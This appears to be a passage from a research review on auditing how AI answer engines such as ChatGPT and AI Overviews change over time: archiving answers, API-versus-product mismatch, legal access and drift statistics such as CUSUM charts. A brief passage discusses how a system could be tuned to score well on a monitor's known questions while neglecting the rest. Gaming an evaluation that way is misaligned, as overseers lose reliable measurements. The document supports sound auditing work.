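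Logs cover only the sites whose owners agree to share them, and the owners with the most at stake may have reasons to refuse. Reddit would be the most informative case. It licenses its content to OpenAI and Google, so some of its material may reach the engines through a data feed that ordinary web logs don't record. Reddit's records of what OpenAI requested before and after 14 August 2026 could show whether ChatGPT had stopped retrieving its threads or only stopped citing them. Reddit has said publicly that the drop had "no meaningful impact" on its business.

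## Keeping dated copies of answers and getting access to them

Auditors need saved answers to rescore old replies, match answers against a server log or compare this June with last January. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can't find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time. An AI Overview disappears when the user closes the page. Even an auditor who still has the old model can't recreate an old answer that relied on search, because the web has changed since.

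### The Internet Archive's daily questions

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, runs the Wayback Machine, which holds about a trillion saved web pages. In November 2025, Gold reported in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved* that the Archive had also begun to save ChatGPT answers and the AI summaries on Google's results pages. Its staff were coming up with hundreds of questions a day based on the news, putting them to chatbots, and recording both the questions and the answers.

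By July 2026 the project had a name, and *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes it as sending a growing variety of questions to many chatbots around the world on a schedule. The Archive saves the exchanges, including multi-turn conversations, in the Wayback Machine and plans to open them to researchers, journalists and policymakers. Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the project a work in progress. The description gives no totals and no way for outsiders to search the collection, so its current size is unclear. Even 200 questions a day would come to 73,000 a year, each with answers from several chatbots.

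This design suits historians. A historian in 2030 who wants to know what chatbots told people the morning after an election will need answers to questions about that election, and a fixed panel written a year earlier would not include those questions.

A set of questions that changes with the news is much less suitable for measuring drift. Suppose an engine calls the facts disputed in 60% of its answers on divisive topics and 20% of its answers on everything else, and that these rates never change. In January, 30% of the questions are about divisive topics, so the engine calls the facts disputed in 32% of all answers. In June, shortly before an election, 70% of the questions are about divisive topics, so the share rises to 48%. Asking 500 questions a day instead of 50 would make both figures more precise, but the 16-point rise would still come from the change in the news.

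The Archive could serve both purposes by re-asking a sample of its old questions every month. It may do this already, judging by its name, but Graham doesn't say whether the scheduled questions keep the same wording. Questions about background facts would work best, since a good answer to "Who is leading in the polls?" should change as the polls do.

*Longitudinal Prompt Methods* describes a project led by Janna Joceli Omena that kept its opening question fixed. From 3 December 2024 until June 2025, her team asked ChatGPT search to define generative AI and explain the role of machine learning. In February they added a follow-up that mentioned having asked the same questions for a couple of months. The answers to the opening question remain comparable if every round began in a new chat with memory off. If ChatGPT stored that remark, however, the later rounds would show how it answers a user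 who has admitted to testing it.

### Old search pages and shared chats

Researchers have recovered old search results that nobody had collected for research. *The Archive Query Log* (Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) draws on the Internet Archive, which kept a page of search results whenever a crawler followed a link to it or a user asked the Wayback Machine to save it. The address of a search page usually contains the query, so the team worked out what search addresses look like on 550 websites and found 356 million matching captures spanning 25 years. A program then extracted the query from each address and, where the team had downloaded the page, the ranked results.

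The log's headline figure of 137 million results pages was an estimate that assumed 70% of the captures would download and the parsers would succeed on 55% of those. At the time, 93% of the pages were still waiting to be downloaded. According to *An Open SERP Mining Infrastructure for the Archive Query Log*, the newer version covers 553 million results pages from 775 search providers, and the team has downloaded and parsed 223 million of them.

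An auditor can use the log to see how results for a query changed over the years if someone saved that query more than once. The 2022 version has 73 million captures of Google searches but only 20 million different queries. Some repeats come from different dates, while others are the second page of the same results. The dates are irregular, and the number of archived results pages dropped between 2004 and 2010 for unknown reasons.

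The same method won't recover most AI answers. A private chatbot conversation has no public address that contains the question, so a crawler can't reach it. An AI Overview appears on a page with such an address, but if a script loads the summary after the page opens, the saved file may not include it. Reimer and colleagues had this problem with DuckDuckGo, whose results their parsers could not read from the saved page.

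Chats that users choose to share are an exception, because sharing gives each one its own public address. A researcher found more than 130,000 of them on the Internet Archive's website, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. Google had earlier listed shared ChatGPT conversations in its search results, and some users may not have realized that strangers could read them.

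Shared chats are a poor measure of drift because people share the answers that amuse or annoy them. Suppose an engine describes fluoride as contested in 40% of answers all year. In January people share 1% of both kinds of answer. By June fluoride has become a political issue, and they share 3% of the "contested" answers but still 1% of the others. "Contested" answers rise from 40% to 67% of shared chats, although the engine hasn't changed. Shared chats also may not show the user's location, memory settings or model.

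Real conversations can still show where an artificial panel goes wrong. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that in conversations with actual users, chatbots cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform, compared with 10.6% to 40.0% in the laboratory. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

Reimer and colleagues let researchers study a search log without giving them a copy, because searches can reveal a person's identity and health. Researchers submit their analysis software to a platform called TIRA, which runs it on the log without internet access, and staff review the output before releasing it. The same arrangement could work for shared chats, although it would not help users who never meant to make their conversations public.

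### What a usable record contains

An auditor can't know in advance which detail will later explain a change. Most of the entries in this table would have prevented or resolved a mistake in one of the earlier audits:

| Item | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact text and punctuation, plus any earlier turns | Trivial edits change the sources in AI Overviews |
| Time | Start and finish, with the time zone | Grok's outdated instructions were live for only 16 hours |
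| Account state | Login, subscription, memory, recent usage | Heavy use can trigger a switch to a smaller model |
| Location | Internet address used, and the place the engine assigned to it | A faulty database can put American machines in Britain |
| Interface | App, website or API, with device, language and settings | ChatGPT behaves differently through its API |
| Reported model | The name shown or returned with each answer | One name can point to several versions over time |
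| Full answer | The raw reply, including errors, refusals and missing answers | New scoring rules have to be run on old replies |
| Links | Every address, its position, and whether it is visible without a click | A display fault can look like a loss of sources |
| Cited pages | A copy fetched within minutes of the answer | Pages change and disappear |
| Parser version | The exact program that extracted the text and links | A better parser finds more citations |

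If the company publishes its system prompts, the auditor can add the version in force that day.

Researchers who keep the raw material separate from anything a program has extracted from it can rerun an improved parser on the originals. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* saved the code of each results page as well as the list of links. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that stores an ordered log of what the user did, keeps page snapshots and search rankings in separate files, and can extract AI summaries. A saved page may not display properly years later, so it helps to keep a screenshot and a plain-text copy too.

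The browser also receives information that it doesn't display. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data ChatGPT's website sent to their browsers, which usually included the searches it had run. When they asked questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English in 96.8% of its responses. GPT-5.3 Instant searched only in English in 67.0% of the responses where the searches were visible. The comparison is rough, because the older model answered only 32 of the 80 questions. Still, an auditor who had saved only the answers might have noticed new sources without learning that the search language had changed.

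Storage is cheap, so there is little reason to save less. The 223 million parsed pages in the newer Archive Query Log take up 44 terabytes, or about 200 kilobytes each. At that size, a panel of 50 questions, each asked three times a day, would fill about 11 gigabytes in a year. Saving ten cited pages per answer would raise this to about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a small portable drive.

A company may dispute an embarrassing answer that exists only on the auditor's computer. To show that nobody edited the saved file later, the auditor can publish a hash of it on the day of capture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any edit to the file changes the code. The hash doesn't prove that the engine wrote the answer. A second organization that independently asks the engine some of the same questions would provide better evidence of that.

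### How far OpenAI's API matches ChatGPT

Collecting answers through an API is much easier than copying them from a chat window, so many auditors use one to stand in for the consumer product. Jiang and colleagues tested how well this works for citations. They took 80 real users' questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and sent each one 20 times to ChatGPT and 20 times to a comparable model in OpenAI's API with web search on. They did this for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 between March and July 2026, collecting all the answers to any one question within three days. They then pooled the 20 runs from each side:

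| | Pages, GPT-5.3 | Pages, GPT-5.5 | Websites, GPT-5.3 | Websites, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API citations that ChatGPT also cited | 16.4% | 23.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| ChatGPT citations that the API also cited | 12.3% | 13.0% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| ChatGPT citations among all sources the API exposed | 22.9% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| The same, with Google results added | 28.3% | 26.2% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

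Even after 20 runs, the API had cited only about one in eight of the pages that ChatGPT cited. The API's citations, everything else its searches exposed, and five pages of Google results together still missed nearly three quarters of the pages and about half of the websites that ChatGPT cited.

These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two products, because ChatGPT's own results also vary between runs. The pages it retrieved in two runs of the same question had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.3. Jiang and colleagues don't report how closely one set of ChatGPT runs matches another on citations, but they could measure this by splitting their 20 runs into two groups of ten and doing the same with the API's runs. If ten ChatGPT runs recovered only 40% of the pages from the other ten, a low figure for the API would be weaker evidence that the products differ.

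The study also counts citations differently for ChatGPT and the API. For ChatGPT, it includes the supporting pages attached to some references, even if the user doesn't see them listed separately. For the API, it counts only direct citations, so the API appears to miss more than it would if the same definition applied to both.

The API and ChatGPT often cite different websites, and the size of the mismatch changes between models. The share of API-cited websites that ChatGPT also cited rose from 27.7% with GPT-5.3 to 40.5% with GPT-5.5, so an auditor looking for drift can't measure the mismatch once and correct for it all year. Part of the rise may come from the test itself, since the researchers used a chat version of GPT-5.3 in the API but the general version of GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off.

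Choosing a smaller API model can make the mismatch far worse. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared consumer products with API models on questions about mental health. These are the numbers of different websites they cited in English:

| Consumer product | Websites | API model | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 641 | GPT-5.4 mini | 21 |
| Google AI Overviews | 468 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 457 |
| Perplexity | 221 | Sonar | 174 |

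GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for about half of its answers and wrote the rest without any sources. Ten destinations received 97.4% of its English citations, compared with 52.0% for ChatGPT. Google's two totals are close, but the sources behind them may differ. Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between the sources cited by AI Overviews and those cited by an earlier Gemini model.

The choice of interface can affect refusals and accuracy as well as citations. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both ChatGPT and the API. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without. The two interfaces often relied on different sources even when they gave the same answer, and sometimes one refused a question that the other answered.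 On one of the two question sets, turning on search reversed which interface was more accurate. Some of the difference in sources was unavoidable, because ChatGPT lists extra sources in a side panel and the API doesn't return them.

Collecting answers from the chat window also has problems. Two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions silently switched to a fallback model, one after 14 successful runs and the other after 16. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking from ChatGPT before the team had finished testing them. An API panel is useful for tracking the API and can suggest where to look for changes in ChatGPT. But a claim about what ChatGPT tells people needs at least a small sample from ChatGPT each time answers are collected, with the model checked for each answer.

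### Blocked archives, terms of service and lawsuits

Auditors who rely on the Wayback Machine for copies of cited pages are losing access to news. In early 2026, *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) listed The Guardian, The New York Times, the Financial Times and USA Today among the publishers that had confirmed they were ending the Archive's access. The publishers worry that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive for free and that readers will use it to avoid paywalls. In April, Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, cited a count of 241 websites that blocked the Archive's crawler, including those of 23 news organizations. Graham told reporters that the Archive has controls to prevent large-scale extraction and was in talks to regain access.

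By June, more than 340 US local news sites had limited the Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted on Techdirt's *internet archive* page. That figure counts individual sites, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier count of 23 organizations. Many of the sites belong to five large publishers, so one company's decision can restrict the Archive's access to dozens of them at once.

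These gaps bias audits. Suppose the Archive has copies of 90% of the news articles an engine cited in January but only 60% of those it cited in December. An auditor who uses only archived pages to check whether citations support the answers will check a smaller share of the cited news articles in December. Reddit barred the Archive in 2025, which also makes it harder to investigate ChatGPT's falling use of Reddit. The safest approach is to fetch each cited page directly when the answer arrives, keep the copy private if copyright requires it, and record every failure.

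Automated access to the answer engines is also legally uncertain. OpenAI's consumer terms have barred users from extracting output automatically, so the company could close an auditor's account in the middle of a series. Paying for an API avoids most of that risk, but the auditor is then measuring a different product. In June 2026, Tori Noble warned in a Techdirt article that some companies were also trying to write restrictions on automated access into the internet's technical standards.

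Many auditors avoid automating Google themselves by buying results from a service such as SerpAPI, which both Grossman and Jiang used. Reddit sued SerpAPI and several other companies in October 2025 over the collection of Reddit content through Google's results. Google sued SerpAPI in December, accusing it of bypassing the technical barriers that protect Google's search pages. If a court or a settlement shuts down such a service, every panel that depends on it will lose its source of results on the same day. An auditor can prepare by using a second collection method on a small part of the panel for several months, so that the two series overlap before one ends.

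Researchers may be able to get access through Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. The requirement applies to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were designated in 2023. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, so there is a strong argument that Article 40 covers them.

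A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or if it is part of a designated service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far more than the threshold, but a large audience doesn't trigger the duty without designation. Article 40 also requires designated services to let researchers use data publicly accessible on their websites. It is doubtful whether this includes an answer that an engine writes for one person and then discards.

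Approved access could still provide things that no outside panel can, such as a dated list of changes to a search system and, if the company kept its logs, perhaps answers that no outsider saved. But applications take time, and companies can object that a request would expose trade secrets. A researcher who notices unusual answers one week can't count on Article 40 to preserve them, so the panel has to save its own copies.

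### The case for permanent monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional audits are no longer enough, and that independent researchers should question many AI systems continuously and keep the answers. They give four reasons. Chatbots change even between announced updates. Their answers usually disappear unless someone saves them. Chatbots are also embedded in larger products, with filters and other software that can alter the answers. And they are increasingly personalized, so two people can get different answers to the same question.

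They compare the idea to the long-running surveys of households, schools and workers that social scientists use. Such surveys are valuable because they provide measurements from before a problem appeared, and nobody runs one because of a single suspected problem. Metaxa's own AI Watchman project is a small version of this, and it had earlier measurements to compare with when GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose in September 2025.

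They also want monitoring that doesn't depend on AI companies' goodwill, because social media companies offered researchers data and later restricted it. They still encourage AI companies to offer cheaper access. They ask universities and foundations to build shared systems, and want a future US administration to fund the work through the National Science Foundation. They also expect some companies to threaten researchers with legal action, and call for laws that protect public-interest audits.

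Metaxa and Engler consider cost the most immediate obstacle. Their early work suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. If the true rate is 40%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so this many repeats will reveal only large changes in a single question. Running the repeats in a single ChatGPT session could also trigger the kind of silent switch that Jiang and colleagues saw.

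The cost of monitoring depends mostly on how much it covers. Cen and colleagues paid about 0.3 cents for each short answer. At that price, sending 50 questions to five models 20 times a week would cost about $780 a year. Sending a thousand questions in ten languages to the same number of models, equally often, would cost about $156,000. Longer answers with web search could easily cost ten times as much, and neither figure includes staff. A university department could afford the smaller project, but the larger one probably needs the shared funding that Metaxa and Engler propose.

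A panel raises fewer privacy concerns than a collection of users' chats, because it can use invented questions and test accounts. But because answers can be personalized, a test account with a short history may not get the answers that a real person with two years of saved conversations gets. Studying real users means asking volunteers to share very private material, and people who agree may differ from those who refuse. A system like TIRA would let researchers analyse the conversations without reading them, but the volunteers might still be unrepresentative.

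A company that knows the monitor's 50 questions could tune its system to improve those answers and neglect the rest, a danger that Metaxa and Engler don't discuss. The auditor can test for this by publishing half of the questions and keeping the other half secret. If the share of complete answers rises from 60% to 80% for the published questions but stays at 60% for the hidden ones, tuning is a likely explanation, provided the auditor assigned the questions to the two halves at random.

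However, the company receives even the hidden questions every time the panel runs, and it could easily recognize identical ones arriving from one account every Monday. It helps to spread the questions over several accounts and times, and to retire some each year after running the old and new ones side by side for a period. The Internet Archive's daily questions are much harder to tune for because the company can't prepare for questions about the next day's news. The Archive's collection could therefore serve as a check on a fixed panel. If answers to the panel's questions keep improving while answers to the daily questions do not, the company may be tuning for the panel's questions.

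## The audits compared, and a design that could detect slow drift

The main audits of AI systems differ most in how long they ran and how often they repeated a question. The last column shows which explanations for a change each design could largely rule out.

| Audit | What it measured | Interval and draws | Main control | Length | Causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | Accuracy, format and opinions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Two dates, mostly 1 draw | Dated snapshots | 3 months | News and search, in most tests |
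| NewsGuard | False claims repeated | Monthly, then quarterly; 1 draw per prompt | Same three prompt types | Since July 2024 | None |
| Dai and colleagues | Refusals to repeat articles | Every two weeks, 1 draw | Frozen article texts | July to September 2025 | Edited articles, live web |
| Cen and colleagues | Wording of election answers | Almost daily, 1 draw | Question types; models with and without web access | 16 weeks | News, for steps in offline models |
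| *Changing Tunes* | Political lean and hedging | Weekly | Same 200 questions | 36 weeks | Changed questions |
| Vasilyev | Scores for political actions | Daily, 2 draws | Same-day repeats; hypothetical reforms | 30 days | Chance, for three changes |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Responses to delusions | Two dates | A second model that stayed level | 2 months | Most grading faults |
| *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* | Grok's stance on abortion | Two dates | Same conversations, named releases | 5 months | Changed questions |
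| The New York Times | Lean of Grok's answers | One replay of several prompts | Restored system prompts | Prompts from May to July 2025 | Changed model or questions |
| SISTRIX | Cited websites | Weekly, 1 draw | None | 17 weeks | None |
| Linehan | Cited pages and wording of AI Overviews | About every two days, 1 draw | None | 1 month | None |
| Mehri and colleagues | Pages cited by AI Overviews | Six days, 3 draws | Same-day repeats | 8 days | Chance |
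| Chen and Koudas | Cited pages | Daily, 1 draw | Separate same-day repeats | 90 days | Much of the chance variation |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations of test pages | Daily, 1 draw | Pages the team published and deleted | 15 days | Other websites, for the invented concept |

The audits agree that AI systems change without notice, and that a single answer is poor evidence of what a system usually says. Their estimates of how fast the systems change differ, mostly because they measured different things. Lists of sources can change a lot within a day, while most of the political scores moved by a fraction of a point in a month.

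The best-explained changes were all abrupt: GPT-4o's new snapshot, Mistral's new interface and Grok's new instructions. In each case the auditor could match the answers with something the company had published. There is much less evidence for slow drift. The two audits that repeated their whole panel on each date lasted 30 days or less, and the longest audit with fixed questions lasted 36 weeks.

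### How long a slow drift takes to show

Suppose an auditor asks an engine 200 questions every week, three times each. An answer scores 1 if it presents its subject as contested and 0 if it doesn't. The share of contested answers starts at 40% and rises by 0.2 percentage points each week. Nobody would notice that from one week to the next, but it adds up to about 10 points in a year.

Two kinds of noise hide the drift. Each answer deviates by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about the most a yes-or-no score can have. All of a week's answers also share a deviation with a standard deviation of 0.03, for example because the engine ran a slightly different configuration that week. The standard error of the weekly mean is

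s = √(0.5² / 600 + 0.03²) = √(0.00042 + 0.00090) ≈ 0.036

The shared deviation makes up less than 1% of the variance of a single answer but 68% of the variance of the weekly mean, because averaging 600 answers shrinks only the variance they don't share. An auditor can easily dismiss the deviation because it is so small in single answers. In a panel of ChatGPT answers, Mehri and colleagues found that differences between days and between occasions explained under 4% of the variance in whether a website was cited. An effect that small can still account for most of the variance of an average if it shifts the answers to many questions in the same direction.

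To test for drift, the auditor fits a straight line to the n weekly means. If the weeks are independent, the standard error of its slope is

SE = s / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

For 26 weeks the denominator is √1462.5, or 38.2, so the standard error is 0.00095. The true drift of 0.002 is then 2.1 standard errors from zero. The next table gives this distance for other lengths and designs:

| Weeks | Total drift | 200 questions | 2,000 questions | 200 questions, correlated weeks |
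|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 points | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 points | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 52 | 10 points | 6.0 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

Doubling the length of the series cuts the slope's standard error by a factor of about 2.8. Asking ten times as many questions barely helps, and even an unlimited number of questions would leave the 26-week figure below 2.6.

If the shared deviation changes from day to day, asking each question once on three different days works better than asking it three times on one day. This raises the 26-week figure to 2.9 with no extra answers. A small part of the panel still needs two draws on the same day to measure the noise floor.

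Spreading the same number of runs over a longer period matters even more. With thirty weekly runs, this drift would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. With thirty daily runs, it would be only 0.4 standard errors from zero, because the share would rise by less than one point in the month. Daily runs are good for finding the date of a sudden change, but a month of them can't reveal a drift this slow.

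The last column of the table gives the results if an unusual week tends to be followed by another, with a correlation of 0.5 between the shared deviations of neighbouring weeks. This might happen if the engine kept each configuration for a few weeks. A run of high weeks near the end of the series can then look like a trend, so the auditor needs about 41 weeks instead of 32 to have an 80% chance of detecting the drift.

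Mehri and colleagues give a rule of thumb for averages. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring observations, n of them carry about as much information as

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a year of weekly averages is worth about 17 independent weeks. They recommend estimating ρ from the panel itself, but a short panel gives a poor estimate. With 26 weeks, its standard error is about 0.2, so the auditor could hardly distinguish 0.3 from zero. It is safer to calculate the result for several plausible values and report how much it changes.

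Similar questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In Kaplan's tests, the answers to six paraphrases of the same question tended to change together, which multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. If that happened in the invented panel, the 26-week figure would fall from 2.1 to 1.6. An auditor who calculates margins of error by resampling therefore has to keep the paraphrases of each question together.

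### Null tests and the smallest detectable change

The calculation above assumes that the auditor knows how noisy the panel is. A null test checks this by comparing two sets of answers collected with nothing changed between them. Kaplan ran one on 40 combinations of models and settings, asking each combination every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance alone should produce.

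In the hypothetical panel, the auditor can run a null test every week by comparing the first draw of all 200 questions with the second. The difference should have a standard error of about 0.05 and fall outside its 95% limits in two or three weeks of the year. If it falls outside them in ten weeks of the year, the draws vary more than the auditor assumed.

This test can't measure the shared weekly deviation, because both draws contain it. Kaplan encountered a similar problem when readings of an unmodified model differed between rented servers by up to about 3 points, which is as large as the shared deviation in the invented panel. To estimate the shared part, the auditor can calculate the variance of the weekly means around their trend line and subtract the variance due to individual answers, which is 0.00042 here.

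The auditor also has to state the smallest change the panel could detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. For a change to be found 90% of the time, it must be 1.16 times as large.

For the invented panel with independent weeks, the smallest detectable drift is 0.85 points a week after 12 weeks, 0.27 after 26 and 0.09 after 52. The actual drift is 0.2 points a week, so the auditor would miss it at 26 weeks in nearly half of such panels. Publishing the 26-week threshold of 0.27 would warn readers that finding no drift by then is only weak evidence against a drift of this size.

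A finding of "no significant change" should come with a limit on how fast any drift could have been. Kaplan reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Suppose the invented panel has an estimated slope of 0.0005 a week after 26 weeks, with a 90% interval from −0.0011 to 0.0021. The range is then ±0.0021 a week, and drift at that limit would amount to about 11 points in a year. This result would support the conclusion that any drift was probably slower than that, but it wouldn't show that the engine was stable.

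Rare outcomes are harder to track. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The average refusal rates that Dai and colleagues measured were also low, so a small change would be hard to detect in a few hundred replies. Asking more questions close to the point where the model starts refusing would help, because the refusal rate on those questions has more room to rise or fall.

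Kaplan found that scoring caused little of the noise. When the automated scorer rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and scoring contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability in the main comparisons. More questions would therefore have improved precision more than a better scorer. This finding applies only to random scoring errors, not to a scorer whose standard changes during the year.

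Even a perfectly consistent scorer can understate a change. When Kaplan gave a scorer medical answers known to be harmful, it recognized 77% of them. Kaplan also trained models on known amounts of harmful advice to see how much the tests would detect. An auditor of an outside engine can't retrain the model, but can test the scoring by mixing a known share of contested answers into a saved set. If the added answers raise the true share by 10 percentage points but the measured share by only 8, the scorer will probably understate real drift too.

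### A CUSUM chart on a short series

A slope test uses the whole series at once. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up small deviations as they arrive, which makes it suited to weekly monitoring. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The auditor first converts each weekly mean into z, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds the baseline. The chart for increases is then

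C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − k), starting from C(0) = 0

The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. Each week the auditor subtracts the slack k so that small chance deviations don't accumulate. The auditor also runs a second chart, with the sign of z reversed, to detect decreases.

The slack, k, depends on the size of change that the auditor wants to catch. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a CUSUM to find where a model's reasoning becomes confident. Each new term in the sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is after a change with how probable it is before. For normally distributed data and a shift of δ standard errors, this logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by δ leaves z − δ/2, so k should be half the shift that the auditor wants to catch. With k = 0.5, the chart is best at catching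 a lasting shift of one standard error, or 3.6 points in the invented panel.

Here is a short invented series with a baseline of 40%, k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Week | Share contested | z | z − k | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | −0.56 | −1.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 42% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 45% | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
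| 7 | 43% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 46% | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.44 |
| 9 | 44% | 1.11 | 0.61 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 46% | 1.67 | 1.17 | 4.22 |

No single week is two standard errors above the baseline, but the chart raises an alarm in week 10. It also suggests when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses the chart to find attack text hidden in prompts, dates a change to the last time the sum was zero before the alarm. That was week 4 here, so the auditor would start looking for causes around week 5. The date is approximate, especially if the change was gradual.

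If the auditor keeps updating the baseline, the chart can miss drift entirely. For example, a baseline that is always the average of the previous 12 weeks lags the current week by an average of 6.5 weeks, during which the invented engine drifts by 1.3 points. That is 0.36 standard errors, less than the slack of 0.5, so the drift never builds up on the chart. A baseline from a fixed early period avoids this.

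The fixed baseline has to be long enough to limit chance error, though. A 12-week average has a standard error of 0.29 on the z scale. If chance makes the baseline too low by that amount, every later week looks slightly high, and a chart for increases would raise a false alarm about every 64 weeks instead of about every 340, assuming the weeks are independent.

### One slope or several small steps

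A CUSUM alarm doesn't show whether the answers changed gradually or abruptly. Comparing how well a straight line and a staircase fit the series may not show this either, because the two can have almost the same shape. One step halfway through the year reproduces 75% of the variance of a straight line, two evenly spaced steps reproduce 89%, and three reproduce 94%.

Even a full year of the invented panel may not show whether a rise was steady or came in steps. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for every number a model fits. With 52 weeks of data, the penalty is about 4 per number, on a scale where the error is the sum of squared misfits divided by s². A line needs two numbers, a starting level and a slope. A staircase with two steps at unknown dates needs five (three levels and two dates), so its penalty is 12 higher. If two equal steps had really caused a rise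 of about this size, fitting a line instead would add only about 4 to the error, so the rule would usually wrongly choose the line.

An auditor who gets release dates from outside the data, as in Vasilyev's test of the Opus 5 episode, doesn't have to search the data for the dates of the steps. The auditor can then fit a separate level for each version and look for any slope that remains within versions.

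This test also requires many weeks of data. If the invented engine had three versions of about 17 weeks each, a steady drift of 0.002 a week within each version would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Finding no slope within versions would therefore be weak evidence that the releases caused all of the change.

Collecting different data is often more useful than trying another statistical test. If the auditor queries both a fixed snapshot of the model and the name that the provider switches to new versions, a trend in both would point to the web, the serving software or the auditor's tools rather than to new versions. Asking 20 of the 200 questions every day would show whether a larger change took one day or three weeks. The auditor also needs to plot each account separately, because a gradual rollout can look like drift when accounts are averaged.

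### False alarms across topics and weeks

An auditor who tracks 12 topics on three engines, as in *Changing Tunes*, has 36 series to test. If nothing changed and the series were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false trends on average, with an 84% chance of at least one.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A series then counts as drifting only if its p-value is below 0.0014, which requires a slope at least about 3.2 standard errors from zero. This protects well against false alarms but makes slow changes in a single topic hard to detect. With about 17 questions per topic, the weekly mean has a standard error of 0.077, so a drift of 0.002 a week would be only 2.8 standard errors from zero after a year, short of the 3.2 required.

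The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, rather than the chance of even one. The auditor chooses q, the share of false alarms they will accept, then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/36, the second with 2q/36 and so on. The procedure flags every series up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

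With q = 10%, the first four limits are 0.0028, 0.0056, 0.0083 and 0.0111. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0021, 0.0035 and 0.0190, and no later p-value falls within its limit, the procedure flags three series. Bonferroni's correction would flag only the first. The looser rule makes sense when an alarm only leads to more draws, and the stricter one when the auditor intends to accuse a company publicly.

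Testing the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the auditor recalculates the slope every week from week 12 to week 52 and stops at the first p-value below 5%, that chance is roughly one in three for a single unchanged series. The auditor can instead fix two test dates in advance and divide the 5% between them, for example 0.5% at week 26 and 4.5% at week 52. The slope must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero at the first test and 2.0 at the second. The early test can still catch a large change, and the final one loses almost no sensitivity.

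A CUSUM chart is designed to be checked repeatedly, but its threshold has to account for the number of charts in use. With independent weeks, a known baseline, k = 0.5 and h = 4, a pair of charts, one for increases and one for decreases, raises a false alarm about once every 170 weeks, so 36 pairs would produce about 11 false alarms a year. Raising h to about 9.3 would cut the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%. If the whole-panel mean followed its expected path exactly, the drift of 0.002 a week would reach the higher threshold in week 27 instead of week 21, an acceptable delay for drift this slow.

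Results from different weeks may not be independent, so textbook thresholds can be far too low. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests CUSUM and four other detectors on long conversations, sets its thresholds using only series in which nothing changed. It picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of those series with any alarm below a chosen limit.

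The same study feeds its detectors a moving average, usually of the last 20 values. Neighbouring moving averages share most of their data. Two consecutive four-week averages, for example, have three weeks in common and a correlation of 0.75 even if the weeks are independent. An auditor who puts such averages into a CUSUM with the usual threshold will get many false alarms. It is simpler to put in the raw weekly means and keep the smoother moving averages for charts.

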